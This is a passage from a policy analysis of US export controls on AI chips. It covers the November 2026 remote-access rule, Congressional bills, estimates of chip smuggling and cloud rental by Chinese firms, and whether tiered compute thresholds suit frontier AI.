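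BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies buying the same chips outside China. ByteDance could therefore apply for H200s in Beijing with some hope of success, but not for its own data centre in Malaysia. The testing requirement explains why BIS wanted the chips to come directly from the United States, but not why an H200 would be more dangerous in Malaysia than in Beijing.

The exception produced little lasting trade. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

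### A draft that graded by quantity

The Commerce Department had promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule with something much simpler. In late February 2026 it sent other agencies a draft that would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The reported conditions depended on quantity:

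| Size of order | Reported condition |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300s | The lightest treatment |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in American data centres, or security guarantees |

The technology site Tom's Hardware reported the lowest tier, and Reuters saw a document describing the other two. A thousand GB300s have about as much computing power as 3,800 H100s, which is more than twice the AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for small orders.

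The top tier looks like an attempt to generalise the deal with the Emirates, as the AI Diffusion Rule had generalised the earlier deal with G42. The investment condition is hard to defend as a security measure, because spending money on a data centre in Texas does nothing to keep chips in Abu Dhabi from reaching China. It makes more sense as a way to keep most of the world's computing power in the United States, a goal the Biden administration had pursued by limiting where American cloud companies could put their chips.

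The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. An American official told Freifeld that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft".

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Eight months later BIS issued a rule that did take effect. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an odd thing for BIS to announce about a regulation it has to administer. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), describes a department "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. President Trump was also about to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the report says he often threatens or imposes technology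 restrictions before such meetings.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means it can take effect before the public comments on it. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to send comments. The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where readers would expect AI. An executive order introduced the term, and an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip such as the H100.

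The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, removing the worldwide licence requirement, the quotas that depended on it and the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the licence exception for companies that develop and manufacture chips, and still claims worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

BIS went back to its earlier list of destinations, which draws on Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 those under US arms embargoes. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are in D:4, so a judgement officials first made about missiles now affects who needs a licence for AI chips.

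BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in these five countries without a licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Microsoft can fill a data centre in Malaysia with H100s on those terms, but a French cloud company cannot. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let both apply for universal validated status, with the same limits on how much they could put in Malaysia.

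The hypothetical Brazilian company that wanted 100,000 H100s near São Paulo no longer faces a quota. But it now needs a licence for chips it could have bought freely before 2025, and there are no published conditions it could meet to qualify for a fixed amount. An American competitor could build the same data centre nearby without a licence, and without having to keep its chips in Brazil below 7 percent of its worldwide computing power.

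The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list without a new rule, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. This gives governments a stronger reason to police their own companies than the AI Diffusion Rule did, because a country that BIS has left off the list could now face these penalties.

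BIS already required factories to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a data-centre AI chip, and therefore needed a licence, unless they could show otherwise. The rule also removes some of the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. Without this change, a company that could not buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and have a Taiwanese factory make them.

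### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The most original part of the rule covers remote access, which means using chips in another country's data centre over a network. BIS had treated renting computing capacity, like using software remotely, as outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

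BIS kept that position but added a new condition to the chips. Anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't escape the control by avoiding obvious questions.

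The threshold of 12 million is equivalent to about 758 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832, which is a small number by the standards of frontier training. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But they could perform the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations used to train Kimi K2 in about 115 days. A Chinese laboratory could therefore stay under the threshold and still train a model like Kimi K2, which was among the best published in 2025.

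Operators could get around a per-building limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings, so BIS also adds up the computing power in "linked data centers". These sites share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. If an operator rents Chinese customers 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Indonesia, each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, which is under the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is about 12.7 million, and the operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating these customers' computing power from the rest. That could make the rule easier to follow, but it could also help a customer rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators.

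The control also covers changes of use. A Finnish data centre might buy 2,000 H100s for a local customer, lose that customer and offer 1,000 of the chips to a company from Shanghai. The operator would need a licence even though the chips stayed where they were, and even if it had bought them second-hand and had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server would not remove the requirement. American controls often don't apply to a foreign product if its American share is small enough, but BIS makes no such exception here.

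Data centres that were already supplying this much computing power before the rule came out must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November. Applying by then is not enough, so operators depend on BIS to decide in time. Those that carry on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS was not entirely sure it could punish the existing services, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". Even so, few operators can risk losing access to the next generation of Nvidia chips.

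BIS will review applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial a Chinese company would face if it tried to buy the same chips for its own data centre abroad. The difference makes some sense, because a company that rents out chips can watch what a customer does with them and cut off its access, whereas a company that owns chips can use them as it likes.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the next video or product to show a customer, are exempt. BIS does not consider them a comparable threat. The exemption spares Chinese social media companies and online retailers much disruption to their foreign business. It is also hard to enforce, because a cluster that ranks videos during the day can train a language model at night, and a customer has a strong incentive to call its workload a recommender.

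### Where each destination stands in December 2026

| Destination | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 favoured partners, such as Japan and Germany | No licence, after a certificate | No licence |
| Most other countries, such as Poland, India and Switzerland | Small orders, quotas or validated status | No licence and no limit on quantity |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Small orders, quotas or validated status | Licence, except for American companies that meet the reporting terms |
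| Others on the restored list, such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Small orders, quotas or validated status | Licence, with large quantities settled by negotiation |
| China and Macau | Presumption of denial for the most advanced chips | Case-by-case review up to the H200's class, presumption of denial above it |
| Other arms-embargoed countries, such as Russia and Iran | Presumption of denial for the most advanced chips | Presumption of denial |

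These entries describe local buyers with no Chinese parent and no large Chinese customers. Companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country still need a licence wherever they buy.

Poland, India and Switzerland gained most from the change. Reliance, for example, could now fill its planned 3-gigawatt site in India with chips it owns. Washington also no longer ranks EU members such as Poland and Portugal below Germany. Singapore and Malaysia were in the same tier as Poland in January 2025, but their companies now need a licence and Polish companies don't.

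China can now apply to import the H200, which was not available to it in January 2025. It has less freedom to rent chips than it did then, when renting a thousand H100s in Malaysia required no American permission.

No new limit on total computing power replaced the country quotas. The remaining volume limits apply to China. One caps sales to China as a share of American sales, and the other caps how much a data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. BIS has also given up the worldwide record of sales that it wanted from universal licensing.

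### How governments and companies reacted

The four Southeast Asian governments reacted much more mildly than Poland had in 2025. Singapore's digital and trade ministries said they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that the government also defended the country as "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Singapore had a particular reason to be defensive because Megaspeed, a cloud company based there, was accused of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, which it denies.

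Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared and did not want to be a hub for moving American goods to China. She promised closer scrutiny, particularly of data centres. Indonesia asked companies how the rule might affect investment. Three days before the announcement, Malaysia's trade ministry had said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips.

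The tone probably differs from 2025 partly because of the reason BIS gave. It told these countries that chips were being diverted through them, which at least some of their governments were already investigating, whereas it had never told Poland what was wrong with its export controls. A government can also respond to a complaint about diversion by improving its customs checks. BIS's exemption for American companies may still become harder to accept once local firms start losing contracts to those companies.

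Data centre operators were cautious. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American provider Digital Realty, pointed out the day after the announcement that it was "still an interim rule". Morrison Foerster said the main points for companies to raise in their comments were the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

### The annual defence bill

Congress is meanwhile trying to put some of these tiers into law through the defence authorisation act. Because it passes this act every year, members can use it to enact measures that might fail alone. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by October 2026.

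Lawmakers want to add three export control measures. Faisal describes them as follows:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips that leave the United States.
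- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving partner governments 150 days to align their own controls.

Senator Jim Banks got the first of these measures into the Senate's defense bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing denounced the measures that month as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). Faisal calls Scott's approval the last one the measures needed to go into the bill. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text. A similar effort failed in 2025,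 when Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove an earlier chip measure.

If the AI OVERWATCH Act passes, BIS will lose its discretion over Blackwell sales to China for 18 months, while they are banned, and will have to give Congress 30 days to object to sales of chips such as the H200. Congress had a similar role over supercomputers after 1997, when its waiting periods kept a threshold in force that ordinary laptops were about to exceed. The Act's 30-day delay is much less likely to cause that problem than the earlier 180-day one. The Blackwell ban carries a greater risk of it, though Blackwell will probably be at least a generation old by the time the ban ends.

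The Chip Security Act would restore some of the information that BIS gave up when it dropped universal licensing. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be software, hardware or "periodic on-site audits". In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can hide things first, and calls for random visits, as in nuclear inspections. This is a fair criticism of audits used alone, but the department may not have to rely on visits, because Nvidia has announced that it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

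## How chips and computing power cross the tiers

An American firm can lawfully sell a chip to a buyer in Malaysia, and a company in Beijing can still end up using it. The buyer may resell the chip to smugglers or turn out to be a Chinese company's subsidiary. The chip may also stay in Malaysia while a customer in Beijing rents it over a network. Every export control based on destination has this weakness, because officials approve a single sale but the chip keeps working for years.

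Leakage was less of a worry for the missile regime because large rocket motors are awkward to hide and nobody can use one from another continent. Even the smallest solid-fuel motor in Category I holds roughly half a tonne of propellant. Chips are much smaller, and *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of smuggling to China by the research group Epoch AI, lists one case involving a college student and six chips. Six chips are no use to a frontier AI developer, whereas six large rocket motors could help a missile programme a great deal. Chip controls can therefore survive some leakage, depending on how much.

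### Smuggling through third countries

Selling a smuggled chip inside China breaks no Chinese law, so part of the trade happens openly. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Among listings that gave stock figures, those for whole servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for separate cards about 400. Taken at face value, the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, and several may be advertising the same chips.

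Epoch's estimate, the most thorough so far, is that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch worked from two directions. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then allowed for false allegations, chips that never arrived and smuggling that nobody noticed. A simplified version of the calculation is:

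chips smuggled ≈ chips allegedly diverted × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the alleged chips reached China and a quarter of all smuggling has been detected, the total is 282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000. The detection rate is the least certain of these numbers. Epoch uses a range of 10 to 80 percent, which in this example gives totals from 1.4 million down to 176,000. Its central estimate of 25 percent draws partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, for lack of closer comparisons.

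The second approach started from the market inside China and multiplied the number of sellers by the chips each one handles in a year. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most handling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The first approach gives a median of 530,000 H100 equivalents and the second 700,000. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both approaches rely heavily on what journalists found. Epoch also acknowledges that averaging the two narrows the range. If both approaches share the same errors, the real uncertainty is wider than the published range.

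Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that work to estimate 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. Epoch's market calculation also draws on CNAS. Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

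Public records of individual shipments show far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. The largest criminal case involves nearly 190 times that amount.

### The Supermicro indictment and the Megaspeed investigation

In that case, federal prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China. By Epoch's count this was about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100 equivalents, half of everything in its list of allegations. Prosecutors say explicitly that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and Epoch reads other passages of the indictment as implying that at least half of the total did.

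Those charges are unproven. On Epoch's list, the cases that have ended in convictions are smaller. A plea deal involving a company called Hao Global covered 1,776 H100s. The US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) reports that 17 people have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

The joint statement's main subject is Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. According to press reporting that Epoch cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. The other 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100 equivalents. They may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia had not catalogued. Epoch's model allows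 for the possibility that none were smuggled.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is still open. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026.

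Singapore police are also still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They found insufficient evidence that the company's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Megaspeed calls its business "legitimate and lawful". On this record, the claim that it diverted chips is a serious but unproven allegation.

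House Democrats also asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick whether American officials had halted or transferred the Megaspeed inquiry, and set a deadline of 1 December for an answer, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

### Buying through a subsidiary

A Chinese company can get chips without smuggling them if its subsidiary in Singapore can buy them openly. BIS had used its headquarters test to prevent this since November 2023, but in May 2026 people in Washington began to ask whether the test had accidentally lapsed.

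The confusion arose because BIS had withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule without repealing it. When BIS wrote the rule, it moved the existing licence requirement for some chips into a different part of the regulations. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) recounts that after the withdrawal, compliance staff at distributors wondered whether the older requirement was suspended too, since it was now part of a rule that nobody was enforcing. On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It alleged that nothing now stopped Chinese companies from getting the most advanced chips.

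BIS responded two days later, on a Sunday, with guidance stating that companies "must continue to obtain an export license" for sales to any buyer with a parent company in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the buyer is. The word "continue" reflects the agency's position that the requirement had been in force without a break since 2023. Bloomberg then reported that officials had spent the week arguing over whether the administration had left a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

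BIS seems to have the stronger legal argument. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for every country, so its text gave Chinese subsidiaries no exemption, and in January 2026 BIS expressly kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies buying H200s abroad. But the same text required a licence for a sale to a Polish university, and everyone understood that BIS would not enforce it there. BIS's promise not to enforce the rule was vague enough to create a gap in practice, though the law itself had none. The number of chips that went through is not publicly known. Sellers who relied on a broad reading of the promise may now face penalties for past shipments.

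The Bureau of Industry and Security settled the matter for the future in November 2026 by rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and restating the requirement. A test based on the parent company still depends on identifying the parent. C4ADS, a specialist investigator working from corporate records, could say only that Megaspeed's ownership is a web whose ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, and a salesperson is unlikely to find out more. Senators raised a separate problem, subsidiaries inside the United States, in a letter to the Commerce Department on 12 November. A sale from Texas to California is not an export, so an export licence requirement does not ordinarily apply.

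### Renting instead of buying

Remote access was the simplest route, and it was generally legal until November 2026. A developer in Beijing could send its code and training data to a data centre abroad and download the finished model weights.

In December 2025 the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That is about 34,000 H100 equivalents, or some 45 times the amount that a data centre may now supply to Chinese companies without a licence. Japan was in the AI Diffusion Rule's most trusted tier, so companies in even that tier can supply computing power to companies from a forbidden one. Carnegie also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the region's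 new capacity for five to seven years.

The total amount of US computing power that Chinese companies rent is unknown because cloud providers do not publish it. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents and thinks the truth is probably near the bottom. The lower bound comes from press reports of particular deals. The upper bound is the most that Chinese companies could conceivably have rented: all the chips available for commercial rent worldwide, excluding those that cloud companies don't own and those that American frontier laboratories use. ChinaTalk's simulation gave about 1 million.

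The Chinese developer Moonshot may have used more than one of these routes. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged in July 2026 that it had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot would have needed an American licence to buy such servers, but renting them in Thailand was normally permitted at the time.

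Moonshot now expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but one source thought the new restrictions could push it into 2027. American companies' defences against distillation had already delayed that model, so the chip rule would not be the only cause.

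People close to the companies made these forecasts a week after the rule took effect, and operators of existing services have until February to get licences. But if Moonshot's forecast is right, rented chips have mattered a good deal. Moonshot could still release models, but it would fall further behind competitors that release them every few months.

### How much gets through

The estimates use the same unit, so they can go side by side, although they cover slightly different periods.

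| Source of computing power | H100 equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled into China | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Through 2025 |
| Chips imported legally or made in China | About 1.2 million | Through 2025 |
| Chips rented abroad | Probably 670,000 to 1 million | Estimates from 2026 |
| H200-class chips licensed for China | About 880,000, few of them delivered | December 2025 to May 2026 |

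The second row follows from Epoch's figures and includes about 220,000 H100 equivalents of Nvidia's H20s. On these numbers, smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies got at least as much computing power from smuggled and rented chips combined as from lawful purchases and their own factories. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher total of about 2.8 million, which two analysts reached independently by different methods. The smuggled share of that total is just under a quarter.

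Most of the licensed chips in the last row have not arrived. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026, including approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. In July, BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler had told the committee that the quantity shipped was "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Several large Chinese companies later received about 10,000 H200s each. So far, China has probably obtained many more advanced Nvidia chips through smugglers than through licensed sales.

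The same release also suggests that the controls are limiting China's supply. Companies asked for permission to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China in those six months. Some of the applications probably overlapped, and buyers may have asked for more than they wanted, but the demand was still several times what smugglers are thought to have delivered in all the years to 2025. Epoch's customs data are consistent with this, showing that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

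Smuggled chips are also less useful to a frontier developer than their total suggests, because training a large model takes many chips in one place with fast connections between them. Chips spread over dozens of buyers can run models but can't easily train a large one. However, a tenth of the smuggled total in a single cluster, running at 40 percent of peak speed, could reach the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 44 days.

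Tighter controls on one route can also push buyers towards another. In roughly the three months after the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to Financial Times reporting that Epoch cites. Stopping Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysia may likewise make smuggled chips more valuable.

### Checking customers and finding the chips

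The first safeguard is for sellers to find out who their customers are. The November 2026 rule requires exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate whether anyone in China or another arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* that Nvidia's board has set up an export control committee to oversee the company's compliance staff.

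A buyer's access to electricity is harder to fake than its ownership records. According to the Supermicro indictment, the pass-through company could not have stored or used the servers it was ordering. An honest buyer of 80,000 such chips would need well over 100 megawatts, and a seller can ask to see the power contract. That check would not have helped much at Supermicro if the charges are true, because the people accused of arranging the sales worked for the seller.

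Reporting lets officials check what sellers tell them. Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times that the United States had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025), and Malaysia set up a task force to tighten its rules. When BIS gave up the AI Diffusion Rule, it also dropped its plan for a worldwide record of sales. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* includes draft regulations for a possible substitute, a chip notification requirement under which exporters would tell BIS about sales without having to wait for a licence.

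A record of sales also makes inspections much more effective. Suppose 50,000 of a company's 136,000 chips really are missing. An inspector who picks ten serial numbers at random from the sales records and asks to see those chips has a 99 percent chance of choosing at least one that is gone:

1 − (86,000 / 136,000)^10 ≈ 0.99

If only 1 percent are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Either way, this takes a few days at most, provided the company lets the inspector in and can't bring chips over from another site in time. Inspectors also have to be looking for signs of smuggling. One broker's order of about 2,400 chips, which Epoch counts as smuggled, was big enough to trigger a visit by Nvidia staff, but they came to check that the equipment was properly installed. C4ADS wants checks on end users to continue after the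 sale.

Chips that report their location would make some of these visits unnecessary. The AI Diffusion Rule suggested timing a chip's replies to a nearby server. If the server is in Singapore, a chip there could reply in one or two milliseconds, while a signal to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds to make the round trip through optical fibre. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, unless someone has extracted its secret key and put it in another device. A slow reply proves very little, because network congestion can also cause delays, and a missing reply could mean that the chip is in China, broken or switched off.

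No American law requires such a system yet. Neither the Chip Security Act, if Congress passes it, nor Nvidia's planned tracking software would reveal where chips that smugglers have already delivered are, unless their new owners cooperated.

Location checks would not detect remote rental. If a data centre in Malaysia rents a chip to a company in Beijing, the chip stays where its owner promised it would be, and it would pass both a timing test and an inspection. To find out who is using it, officials have to rely on what the data centre knows about its customers, and a customer can sign up through a company in a permitted country.

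## Whether graded tiers suit frontier AI

Even if nobody could smuggle or rent a chip across a tier, graded controls might not suit frontier AI. The missile regime had its best results with large rockets, and five questions help to explain why:

- Is there an identifiable item whose control limits the danger?
- Does the threshold keep its meaning as technology improves?
- Do the suppliers act together?
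- Can a presumption of denial last when the item has civilian uses?
- Does the danger cross a border as an export?

The answers are mostly yes for large rockets, although China stayed outside the regime and space launchers never fitted it well. For AI, the answers depend on whether governments grade items or destinations, and on which item they choose.

### Candidates for an AI Category I

Officials have to be able to recognise a Category I item, and refusing it has to make a difference. A large rocket passes both tests. AI has three candidates:

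| Candidate | What officials can measure | Would refusing it limit the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast chips | TPP and the number shipped | Only if the buyer can't get large numbers elsewhere |
| Unpublished model weights | Training operations, from the developer's records | Yes, until someone leaks them or publishes a model as good |
| A measured capability, such as exploiting software flaws | Test results for a finished model | Yes, but the control has to attach to weights or access |

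Chips are the easiest to count, but a single H100 is not dangerous the way a single ballistic missile is. Buyers can also make up for slower chips by using more of them. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that Chinese laboratories with H200s could build training clusters as powerful as the leading American ones at about 50 percent higher cost. A limit on chip speed alone therefore mainly makes large clusters more expensive, and a government that wants to prevent them has to limit quantity too.

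Model weights are a closer match for the missile, and the cluster that trained them is then the equivalent of the factory. The missile regime's ban on exporting factories would suit clusters poorly, though, because they are closer to general-purpose machine tools. A cluster that trains a frontier model can also run a bank's chatbot or model the climate.

The number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to whether its weights are dangerous. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that helps non-experts design a weapon. Such a specialised model might need far fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case 4E091 would have missed it. Testing could catch it, although tests have problems too.

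The best candidate for restriction is probably the unpublished weights of models that testing has shown to be dangerous. Sorting destination countries into tiers can't determine what to restrict, because regulators must still decide which items to withhold from countries outside the trusted group.

### How many chips fit in 790 million TPP

The AI Diffusion Rule would have given each second-tier country 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. How many chips that covers depends on their generation. NVIDIA lists a dense 4-bit speed of 108,000 trillion operations per second for a board of eight B300s, or 13,500 trillion per chip. Multiplying that by four bits gives each chip a TPP of 54,000. For Rubin, the generation now in full production, NVIDIA lists 35,000 trillion per chip, which gives a TPP of 140,000.

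| Chip | TPP | Chips in 790 million TPP | H100s with the same total 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 49,900 | 49,900 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,900 | 49,900 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 14,600 | 33,300 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 5,600 | 49,900 |

In early 2025, CSIS projected that the allocation would cover about 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. It would cover fewer of Nvidia's Rubin chips than that, so the number has fallen below the projection a year early.

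Having fewer chips does not always mean having less computing power, as the last column shows, but the B300 is an exception. BIS uses the precision that gives a chip its highest TPP, and the B300 is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress knew of no leading developer that trained large models in a way that benefited from that speed. A country that used its allocation on B300s and trained at 8 bits would have got a third less computing power than one that bought H100s. At 16 bits, an allocation of Rubins would be less than half as fast as an allocation of H100s. The old supercomputer ratings had a similar fault.

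TPP also leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for running models. BIS accounted for memory in its January 2026 rule for China, but it based the November threshold for remote access on TPP alone.

The larger problem is that fixed compute limits quickly fall behind the frontier. Nvidia describes a national AI project in Japan with 27,500 Rubin chips, which total 3.85 billion TPP, nearly five times India's basic three-year allocation. The November 2026 rule also sets a fixed threshold, 12 million TPP, which is about 758 H100s but only 85 Rubins. Nvidia sells Rubins in racks of 72, so a data centre can rent one rack to Chinese customers without a licence but would need a licence to rent them two.

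### Better algorithms and longer thinking

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers get more out of the same chips. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their range was 5 to 14 months. If the trend continued, 790 million TPP would go about 23 times as far at the end of 2027 as at the start of 2025:

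2^(36 / 8) ≈ 23

Across their range, the answer varies from 6 to 150 times. The estimate is also dated, and it measures how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can help build a weapon.

Still, if the central figure is right, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in January 2025 would need only about 4.4 × 10^24 by the end of 2027. A cluster of 757 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could do that in less than six months, and a data centre can now rent that many H100s to Chinese companies without a licence.

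A fixed quota can therefore become too strict or too loose, depending on its purpose. If the aim is to keep a country a year behind the leaders, the quota becomes stricter every year as the leaders buy more and better chips, but officials could correct this with an annual review. A quota meant to keep a particular dangerous ability from spreading becomes looser, because the ability takes less computing power each year. To correct this, officials would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered computers that ordinary businesses need. The missile regime has had an easier time because the weight of a crude nuclear warhead doesn't fall nearly as fast as the computing power needed for a given AI ability, which halves every eight months.

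Developers also get better results by using more computing power after training. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early example. According to the Rhodium Group, it performed better when it had more time to reason before answering. NVIDIA, which profits from demand for computing power, says that AI agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional applications.

A threshold based on training operations, like the one in 4E091, doesn't count the computing used to run a model. Chip limits cover both uses, because the same chips train models and run them. How much that helps depends on the danger. Quotas would hold back a government that wants to run a million hacking agents, because it needs a lot of chips. They would do little to stop a terrorist group that needs one good answer, since it can run a stolen model on a few servers.

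### Who supplies the chips

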